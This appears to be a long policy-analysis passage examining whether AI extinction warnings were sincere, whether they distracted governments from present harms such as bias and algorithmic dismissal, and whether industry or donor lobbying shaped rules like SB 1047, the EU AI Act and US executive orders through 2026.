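Some critics go further and argue that companies promoted the fear deliberately. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette manufacturers. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. In December 1953, the heads of several American tobacco companies met and chose to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research, a tactic other industries copied. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by talking about an enormous future danger, which makes present problems look small and suggests that only the people who built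 AI can control it.

He cites the pause letter, which some executives signed without pausing any work. He also says that Elon Musk used the same trick in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, a theoretical transport system, to stop a high-speed railway in California.

The failure to pause is weak evidence of bad faith. The signatories wanted all laboratories to stop together, and a company that stopped alone would have fallen behind its rivals without removing the danger. They also asked for audits and legal liability, which people trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to request. Even if Kayser-Bril's hyperloop story is right about Musk's motives, Musk was only one of thousands of signatories.

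A company can profit from a warning whether or not it is sincere, so profit alone cannot settle the question. A useful test needs evidence that would differ between sincere and invented warnings. If executives had invented the fear to sell products or avoid rules, they should have started voicing it once they had products to sell, and people with nothing to gain should have been less worried.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes the risk seriously, collected evidence on both points. His *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) reproduces part of a 62-page debate from October 2013 in which Dario Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, did not then work in the technology industry, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half saw at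 least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Some employees also risked money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

This makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the fear. Alexander goes too far in calling the corporate explanations "clearly false", because a sincere executive can still choose when to repeat a warning and how loudly. Kayser-Bril himself doubts there was a secret plan and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how powerful the story was and used it. That is plausible, but proving it would require something like the records of the Plaza Hotel meeting.

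Swoboda and colleagues add that the strategy would have been risky, since frightened politicians might regulate more. They also cite a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company's contracts discouraged staff from taking safety concerns to regulators. They take this as a sign that OpenAI wanted less talk of danger, but the evidence is ambiguous, because a company might talk openly about the power of future machines while hiding the faults of its current ones.

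### The case that extinction is a distraction

Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan (2023) replied to the extinction statement on the day it appeared, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They accept that the progress of 2023 may have made a rogue AI more likely, but argue that people using AI recklessly or maliciously could do the same damage much sooner. They also think most signatories believed that runaway AI would require a scientific breakthrough nobody could yet foresee. If so, they argue, governments should deal first with the harms already happening. They add that anyone who thought the danger was imminent should have been shutting down data centres.

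Lazar and colleagues' argument is about priorities and would hold even if no official had been distracted. It is persuasive about which rules to write first, since nobody in 2023 knew which rules would prevent a catastrophe. It is weaker as a reason to delay research, because preparing for a distant danger can take years. Lazar and colleagues partly accept this, since they wanted institutions that would reduce existing risks and leave society better prepared for new ones.

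On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union federations representing tens of millions of workers (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They complained that the government had shut out the people most affected by AI while large companies helped to shape the rules. They objected to speculation about "remote" existential risks when algorithms were already getting people sacked and profiling them unfairly for loans.

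The complaint about the guest list is valid whatever one thinks of extinction risk, because trade unions know more than AI developers about software that manages workers. But an unrepresentative guest list does not prove that governments neglected present harms elsewhere.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* attributes the distraction to people and institutions having limited attention and taking cues from one another about where to direct it. This is surely true, but the attention given to extinction might have come from subjects unrelated to AI, and it might also have spread to AI's other harms. City A.M.'s *Obsessing about the existential risk of god-like AI misses the point* reports that someone at the 2023 Conservative Party conference said only "life and death" would get people round the table. The article, which complains about the summit's priorities, also describes a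 wave of events on AI and work that campaigners organised in response.

Some measures also address both present harms and extinction risk. An opinion article in TIME points out that independent auditors have already uncovered bias in facial recognition and could one day detect a model evading human control. Other measures do compete. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased material from training data, which may do nothing to reduce extinction risk.

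Kayser-Bril thinks politicians were distracted, and his main example is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. He says she repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised the American companies' voluntary rules "a few seconds later", and within months pushed to water down much of the AI Act. That sequence would suggest that fear of extinction helped the industry escape binding law.

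*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (von der Leyen, 2023) gives a different impression. Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in full, but the first policy she discussed after it was the AI Act, which she wanted the European Union to adopt "as soon as possible". She next proposed an international scientific panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. She came to the voluntary American rules about 350 words after the quotation, and added that companies in Europe should follow the principles of the AI Act voluntarily until it came into force. She was using the warning to argue for a binding law that was mostly about present harms.

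Kayser-Bril does not say which parts of the Act she later tried to weaken, or how extinction risk was connected to that effort. He is right that official language had changed. The Commission's earlier documents on AI risk had not discussed the collapse of society, but by 2023 its president was quoting a warning about extinction to the European Parliament.

### What frightening headlines did to readers

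Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, with 10,800 people in all.

| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
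| 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain |
| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how much they would matter.

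The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. In every group in the third study, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

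One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so they corrected for the chance that some effects would appear by luck. After the correction, this effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). It did not recur in the larger third study, where the estimate was slightly positive. That study had no British participants, though, so it could not rule out an effect confined to Britain.

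Hoes and Gilardi's title therefore slightly overstates their evidence, which shows no consistent distraction. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines read once, whereas critics worry about months of coverage. Participants could rate every danger highly, but a minister with one slot in the parliamentary timetable has to choose.

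That last limitation matters most, because public concern is not the same as a government's agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction in a review of the research. Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against the idea that individuals are easily distracted, but not against the possibility that institutions moved their money, expertise and regulatory effort. The review contrasts these results with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms researchers have already documented.

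### What governments worked on

Biden's executive order suggests that extinction risk did not crowd out present harms in Washington. The opening paragraph of *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers and weaker competition before national security. At most 15% of the order's requirements concerned extreme risk. The main evidence that extreme risk took priority is that those requirements had deadlines more often than the others. Trump cancelled the order's measures on present harms in 2025, but he cancelled the reporting duty for frontier models at the same time, so a preoccupation with extinction can't have been the reason.

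The European Union's AI Act fits the distraction argument even less well. Of its 113 articles, adopted in 2024, 44 deal with "high-risk" uses such as hiring and lending, and six with general-purpose models. Counting articles is a crude measure because some matter much more than others, but the Act also covers the harms that the civil society groups described to Sunak.

| Harm named in the letter | Treatment in the AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
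|---|---|
| Dismissal by algorithm | Strict duties for systems used in decisions about promotion or dismissal |
| Unfair profiling for loans | Strict duties for systems that judge people's creditworthiness |
| Biometric surveillance | Ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions |
| Predictive policing | Ban on predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone |

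Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models to this list and removed nothing from it. They did soften the Act in one important way, by letting a company argue that a system used for a listed purpose poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the strict duties. But national governments had already proposed a similar exemption in December 2022, months before the extinction statement.

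In California, by contrast, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic harm, and signed several others on deepfakes and similar problems, as Swoboda and colleagues note. One of his objections to SB 1047 was that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

Charitable funding did not stop either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's previous grant to the group, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount almost quadrupled. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work mainly on present harms. Foundations take months to approve grants, so these figures don't rule out a slower effect.

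Britain is the critics' strongest example. Three of the summit's four discussions of risk dealt with extreme dangers, and only one with issues such as democracy, human rights and fairness. The government said it did not mean to belittle other harms, but thought existing international bodies and national laws could deal with them better. An international meeting is a sensible place to discuss a global danger, but that defence works only if a government is dealing with the other harms at home, and Britain had no new AI law to do so.

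Several people noticed the gap at the time. Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology, told PoliticsHome (*Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit*) that global frontier risks should not draw attention away from domestic problems such as bias. He wanted ministers to publish an analysis of where existing regulation fell short. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the government had first planned a summit "very much about existential risk and biosecurity". The government added subjects such as misinformation after hearing objections over the summer.

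Even so, ministers decided against new laws on present harms in March 2023, before Sunak took up extinction risk, so the new priority cannot have caused that decision. The new priority may have made the decision easier to maintain, by letting the government look active on AI without confronting employers or the police. To show that, a critic would need evidence that ministers were ready to legislate and changed their minds.

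Researchers could also test the claim across many more policies. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) describes a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that scored more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents on how fully they cover each of 24 kinds of AI risk. The collection includes most federal laws and regulations enacted or proposed since 2020, so it covers policy before and after the 2023 turn. If coverage of discrimination and fraud fell after mid-2023 while coverage of extreme risks rose, the critics would have much better evidence than the choice of topics at one summit. This comparison would still miss cases where a law stays in place but the officials who should enforce it are busy with something else.

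## Testing the claim of lobbying

AI companies and wealthy donors both tried to influence governments' AI policies in 2023. Their interests differed, though critics who blame lobbying often treat them as one group. A company may ask for a safety rule because it expects the rule to hurt its competitors more than itself. A donor who fears extinction may expect no profit but can still gain too much influence by paying for the staff and research that politicians rely on.

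### How a safety rule can protect the firms it governs

Regulatory capture means steering public rules towards the interests of the firms they govern. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call a policy captured only if industry influence caused it and it harms the public interest. By this definition, a company has not captured officials if it persuades them to write a good rule, or if it benefits from a bad rule they would have written anyway.

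*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that a few large companies have more money than the general public and more reason to care about any one rule. The risk that they will sway regulators grows when a technology changes quickly and the companies understand it better than the regulators do, as with frontier AI.

In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that established firms often want strict rules because these keep newcomers out. An AI safety rule could do this by imposing fixed costs. Suppose that audits, lawyers and paperwork cost every developer $2 million a year. A company with sales of $10 billion would spend 0.02% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with sales of $10 million would spend 20%.

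A licence creates a further barrier, because a newcomer needs official approval before it can compete. Limits on open models could remove free competitors. If developers had been held responsible for how others used downloaded copies of their models, Meta might have stopped publishing its model weights. OpenAI would have lost little, because it mostly sold access to models on computers it controlled.

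These barriers mostly disappear if the rule exempts small competitors. With a high compute threshold, the rule doesn't cover a start-up until it can afford an enormous training run, and by then compliance is a minor expense. An economist at an American think tank told Wei and colleagues that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

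Companies can also capture policy by obtaining weak rules, or none. If that happened in 2023, it would suggest that governments underreacted to AI.

### Altman's request for licences

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license the development of AI above a certain level of capability. OpenAI was then selling one of the few models that might have needed a licence. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that critics suspected licences would protect the company from competitors. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, also endorsed licences that May.

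But Altman told the same senators that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source developers and researchers working "at a smaller scale". Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) links this to the familiar tactic of large companies talking about small ones to advance their own interests. Leach may be right about the tactic, but a law that really exempted small rivals would do little to keep them out of the market.

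Other companies did not support the idea. At the same hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In June, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known accusation of capture in an essay that month. He borrowed an old explanation of American bans on alcohol, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers because they sold illegal drink. In his version, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who hoped regulation would create a cartel protected from start-ups and open models.

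Andreessen had an interest too, because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups. Wei and colleagues cite him among the corporate figures whose accusations of capture seem self-serving. *Reverse regulatory capture* names this tactic, in which an industry complains of capture in order to block regulation. Having an interest does not prove either Andreessen or Altman wrong. The better test is how the supposed cartel behaved when California legislators wrote an actual bill in 2024.

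### Who spoke at the Senate hearings

Altman testified at the first of six hearings on AI oversight that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach analysed all six and describes the participants as "overwhelmingly" from the technology industry. In one passage she counts 10 industry representatives among 16 participants, but elsewhere she gives the total as 21, which matches the number of people named in her appendix.

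| Affiliation in Leach's appendix | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry combined with academia or research | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| Others, from universities, the media and state government | 8 |

On these figures, 38% of the witnesses represented only the industry, and 62% had past or present ties to it. The 62% includes Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who testified at a hearing on insiders' perspectives. Three of the eight industry witnesses ran smaller companies and testified at a hearing on election deepfakes. The industry was well represented, but "overwhelmingly" is too strong.

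Leach found that industry witnesses kept claiming that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies had to stay ahead of China. Senators repeated these claims, sometimes without the original qualifications. Altman had said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer, but at the next hearing Senator Blumenthal included curing cancer in a list of AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal also said he did not expect a pause in AI development.

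These claims all support leaving AI companies alone, and none depends on a fear of extinction. Leach's method cannot show that the witnesses changed any senator's mind, because senators may already have believed the claims. Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later proposed licences with Senator Hawley, so he had not accepted the whole argument.

### How companies can weaken rules

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Most worried that industry would obtain weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One of those three thought AI companies were not yet trying to do this because they had not sold their products successfully. Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American policy.

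In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Some cited voluntary promises, which can turn a company's existing practices into the starting point for a law. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want this because it would avoid new spending while its competitors had to catch up. Seventeen interviews are a small sample, and Wei held a fellowship at RAND, a think tank that critics accuse of spreading donors' fears about AI. The team also studied only industry influence, so their results don't show how much influence donors had.

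*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how safety research can help to hold off regulation. Developers promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has become dangerously capable, and they present the tests as rigorous enough to make these promises credible. But when legislators propose binding rules, the same developers say that the science of testing is too young. Dario Amodei wrote of California's SB 1047 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to officials in 2023.

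A company can replace a flawed test in a week, but a legislature may take years to correct a flawed law. Given how little anyone knew in 2023, this was a good argument for waiting to legislate, whoever made it. It becomes less convincing if companies repeat it for years while they alone decide what to test and publish. Yew and Judge claim only that the safety methods also serve the companies' interests, not that the methods fail.

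Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, make the much stronger claim that the largest companies' influence threatens the rule of law. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found less cause for alarm in the one channel of influence they studied. They examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups did, so there was little sign that they were overwhelming officials with technical material. Companies can still make their case in private meetings, which leave researchers much less to study.

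### Donors who feared extinction

The charge against donors became prominent in October 2023, when Politico described a network built by Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), the foundation had by then spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI.

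In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in government and think tanks. Politico found Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity in the offices of the three senators who were leading on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, the majority leader. Another fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal.

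The foundation also paid for research and campaigning. It gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022, a few months before the Center organised the extinction statement. In spring 2023 it gave RAND more than $15 million to study advanced AI and biosecurity. That April, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet.

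RAND also had some part in Biden's executive order. In October 2023 its chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" a major executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. "Informed" could mean anything from drafting a clause to supplying background reading, and Matheny had reason to praise his staff's work.

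Critics saw a conflict of interest as well as an ideology. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on the company's board. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench the leaders because only some companies could cope with it.

In response to the accusations, Horizon's director said it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or pursue particular policies. But Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued "ideological diversity". RAND said its rules prevented funders from influencing its conclusions, and described Alstott's plan as unfinished. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic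 into philanthropy.

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, argued that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller developers. His argument fits a law with a high threshold, but Raji was right about the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which had no exemption for small companies.

Donors who lobby out of fear are not engaged in regulatory capture as Wei's team define it, unless they act for the industry. They could still have caused an overreaction by making the evidence look stronger than it was. If several of the experts officials relied on worked for organisations with the same funder, officials may have mistaken one body of opinion for several independent ones. This is a good reason to demand disclosure of funding, but the concern does not apply to Geoffrey Hinton or the many researchers who reported similar worries in anonymous surveys.

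The donors' grantees also did not get everything they wanted. Alstott and Matheny both recommended licensing, but Biden's order only required developers to report. The Washington Examiner later counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows had published criticism of the extinction argument. Both sides told Politico that the network had grown because Congress had so few technical staff.

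The Trump administration revived the accusation in September 2026. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a senior official there called the movement's ideology dangerous. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the attacks as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. The movement's donors were by then a poor explanation for that anxiety, since 63% of Americans in a poll Forlini cites thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

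### The fight over SB 1047

Most of the large AI companies fought SB 1047, which they should have welcomed if they wanted safety rules to keep rivals out. The bill's $100 million threshold would have spared most start-ups. The AI Now Institute says that large parts of the industry opposed even this narrow bill "with all their might".

OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Google also opposed it. Meta objected that developers of open models would be held responsible for what other people did with those models. Yew and Judge report that the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill. Andreessen Horowitz and many start-up founders also opposed the bill, so the companies accused of acting as a cartel were on the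 same side as their supposed victims.

Anthropic took a middle position. It first asked for changes, and legislators dropped a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, the owner of the AI developer xAI, supported the bill. The two companies could have hoped to gain an advantage over OpenAI and Google, but the law would have covered their largest models too.

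Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it ignored smaller models, took no account of whether a system was used in a risky setting, and could give the public a false sense of security. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

The veto gave OpenAI, Google and Meta what they wanted, although Newsom's main objection differed from theirs. A law that followed his reasoning might have covered more companies, including small ones. His remark about California's AI companies suggests that their economic importance also influenced him, but a politician can care about local jobs without being captured by the industry. Nor does the fact that the companies wanted the veto prove that they caused it. Lobbying probably contributed, but only records of Newsom's deliberations could show how much.

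A year later, on 29 September 2025, he signed a successor, SB 53, which requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Its main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Legislators left out SB 1047's compulsory audits, its shutdown rule and its duty to guard against critical harm from modified models.

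Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. The largest developers had already published safety plans voluntarily, so SB 53 partly turned their existing practice into law. This is close to what the former congressional staffer had described to Wei's team, except that the revenue limit spared small competitors. Companies probably got a weaker law than they would have faced without lobbying, but the public gained promises that the state could enforce.

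### Money for and against frontier rules

The companies' lobbying budgets grew mostly after governments made their 2023 decisions, so that growth cannot explain them. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $37 million on federal lobbying between the start of 2024 and September 2026, roughly half of it in 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States had already more than doubled in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. However, many of these lobbyists may have been responding to the new interest in regulation.

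By 2024 a well-funded campaign was working against strict safety rules. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* names IBM and Meta as its leaders, with support from Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The lobbyists presented AI as a business opportunity that would go to China under strict rules, and some worried lawmakers softened their language.

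All companies and groups together spent a record $130 million lobbying on AI in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, gives company totals for the first half of 2026.

| Company | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 |
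|---|---|
| Google | about $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | about $5 million |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million |

Anthropic, the most consistent supporter of frontier rules among them, accounted for about a fifth of the total. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the following three months (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). But these companies also lobby about data centres, chips and much else, so the totals cannot show how much they spent supporting or opposing safety rules.

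Election spending gives a clearer comparison. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of them fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the network's aim to "oppose policies that stifle innovation". Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another major donor. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards.

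Public First's main known backer is Anthropic, which announced a $20 million donation, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Amodei gave $1 million himself, and that Anthropic barred an affiliated non-profit from using the company's money on elections. The known donations favour the opponents of strict rules, but both sides have received money, so a campaigner quoted by POGO exaggerated in saying that "all of the money" was against regulation.

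According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional races. The most expensive race was the Democratic congressional primary of Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's frontier AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety.

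In that race the side that wanted stronger rules spent nearly twice as much and still lost. Leading the Future's general election spending also achieved little, since most of it went to safe seats. Spending large sums suggests that companies and investors care about the rules, but it is weak evidence that they control them.

### Which rules capture explains

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework fits Stigler's theory best. It proposed licences with no exemption for small firms, and Altman had asked for licences four months earlier. Blumenthal's office would not say whether the fellow who had worked at OpenAI was helping with the plan. Even if he was, the framework protected nobody because it never became law.

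The voluntary commitments of July 2023 look more like industry influence against strict rules. The companies made promises that nobody could enforce, which may have delayed stricter regulation. However, the White House could not impose such regulation without Congress and may have taken the best deal available.

Some people also blamed lobbying for the Bletchley Declaration. According to City A.M.'s *‘Doom mongering’ Bletchley Declaration slammed by tech experts for lack of scope*, Lewis Liu, who ran an AI company, complained that Big Tech had set the declaration's agenda. Britain's AI minister told the newspaper he would "absolutely hate" to see the big laboratories capture regulation. Companies may well have influenced which risks the governments discussed. But the declaration placed no duties on anyone, so it could not have kept start-ups out of the market.

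Regulatory capture by AI companies is a poor explanation for Biden's reporting requirement. Complying cost each company roughly $67,000 a year, too little to exclude anyone who could afford to train a frontier model. Donors and the researchers they funded are more likely to have influenced the requirement, and their role deserves more scrutiny than it received in 2023. The requirement was still a modest response to the available evidence, whoever suggested it.

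Regulatory capture explains the defeat of SB 1047 better than it explains the bill itself, since most of the companies the bill would have governed opposed it. Where AI companies changed the outcome, they mostly seem to have weakened the rules. Anyone who thinks governments overreacted in 2023 therefore needs an explanation other than corporate lobbying, except for licensing proposals that no legislature passed.

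## Following the 2025 retreat and the 2026 return of oversight

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes his campaign promise to repeal a "dangerous" order "that hinders AI Innovation". He revoked the whole order, including the duty to report large models and the measures on present harms.

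Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance spoke at an AI summit in Paris, a successor to the one at Bletchley Park. He had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He said such conferences tended to be "too risk-averse" and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

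Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, not on free speech or deciding what counts as bias. Later that year the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

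The Commerce Department also withdrew a rule from the last days of Biden's presidency that would have added model weights to the list of export-controlled technologies. A Harvard Law Review blog essay dates the withdrawal to May 2025.

Republicans in Congress then tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. In December Trump tried to do the same by executive order. According to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, he told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. He also set up a team of government lawyers to challenge such laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by himself, and California and New York kept their laws on frontier models. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department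 joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms.

Europe slowed down too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's strict duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, arguing that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The proposal largely left alone the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which had already begun to apply in August 2025.

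The 2025 retreat looks more like a general turn against regulation, with an exception for national security, than regret over a panic about extinction. Governments that regretted such a panic would have cut the measures against extreme risks and kept the others, but they did almost the reverse. Europe proposed delaying its rules on hiring and lending while its rules on frontier models went ahead. Britain's institute kept its work on weapons and dropped its work on bias. American officials ended the reporting duty, but they also ended Biden's civil rights measures and went to court against a discrimination law.

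The testing bodies survived under their new names. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the American institute examine their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not require anyone to publish the results. The agreements still gave the government a team that knew how to test such models, which it needed in 2026.

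### The order of June 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos changed the administration's position. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026), by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, quotes a national security contact as saying "No one cared about AI until Mythos". That is an exaggeration, since plenty of people had cared in 2023.

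On 4 May the New York Times reported that officials were discussing a formal government review of new models. Some wanted the National Security Agency, the White House's cyber office and the director of national intelligence to run it. Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) contrasts this with Biden's system, under which specialists at a standards agency tested models with the companies' consent and could not block a release. Marc Andreessen had said that Biden's approach would impose a tyranny beyond anything communists or fascists had imagined.

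Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May and invited AI executives to the ceremony. He cancelled the signing after a night of lobbying by Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar". Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to America's lead over China.

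On 2 June the president signed almost the same text as the draft. The draft had let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before sharing it with other partners, and the final order cut this to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR's Sean Cooksey thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle to delay the order but "lost the war". Several of the most powerful people in the industry had lobbied the president directly but got only a shorter review period.

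The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for early access to those models, and to choose with developers which "trusted partners" would get them next. Trump added that this part of the order did not authorise compulsory licensing, though some of his officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

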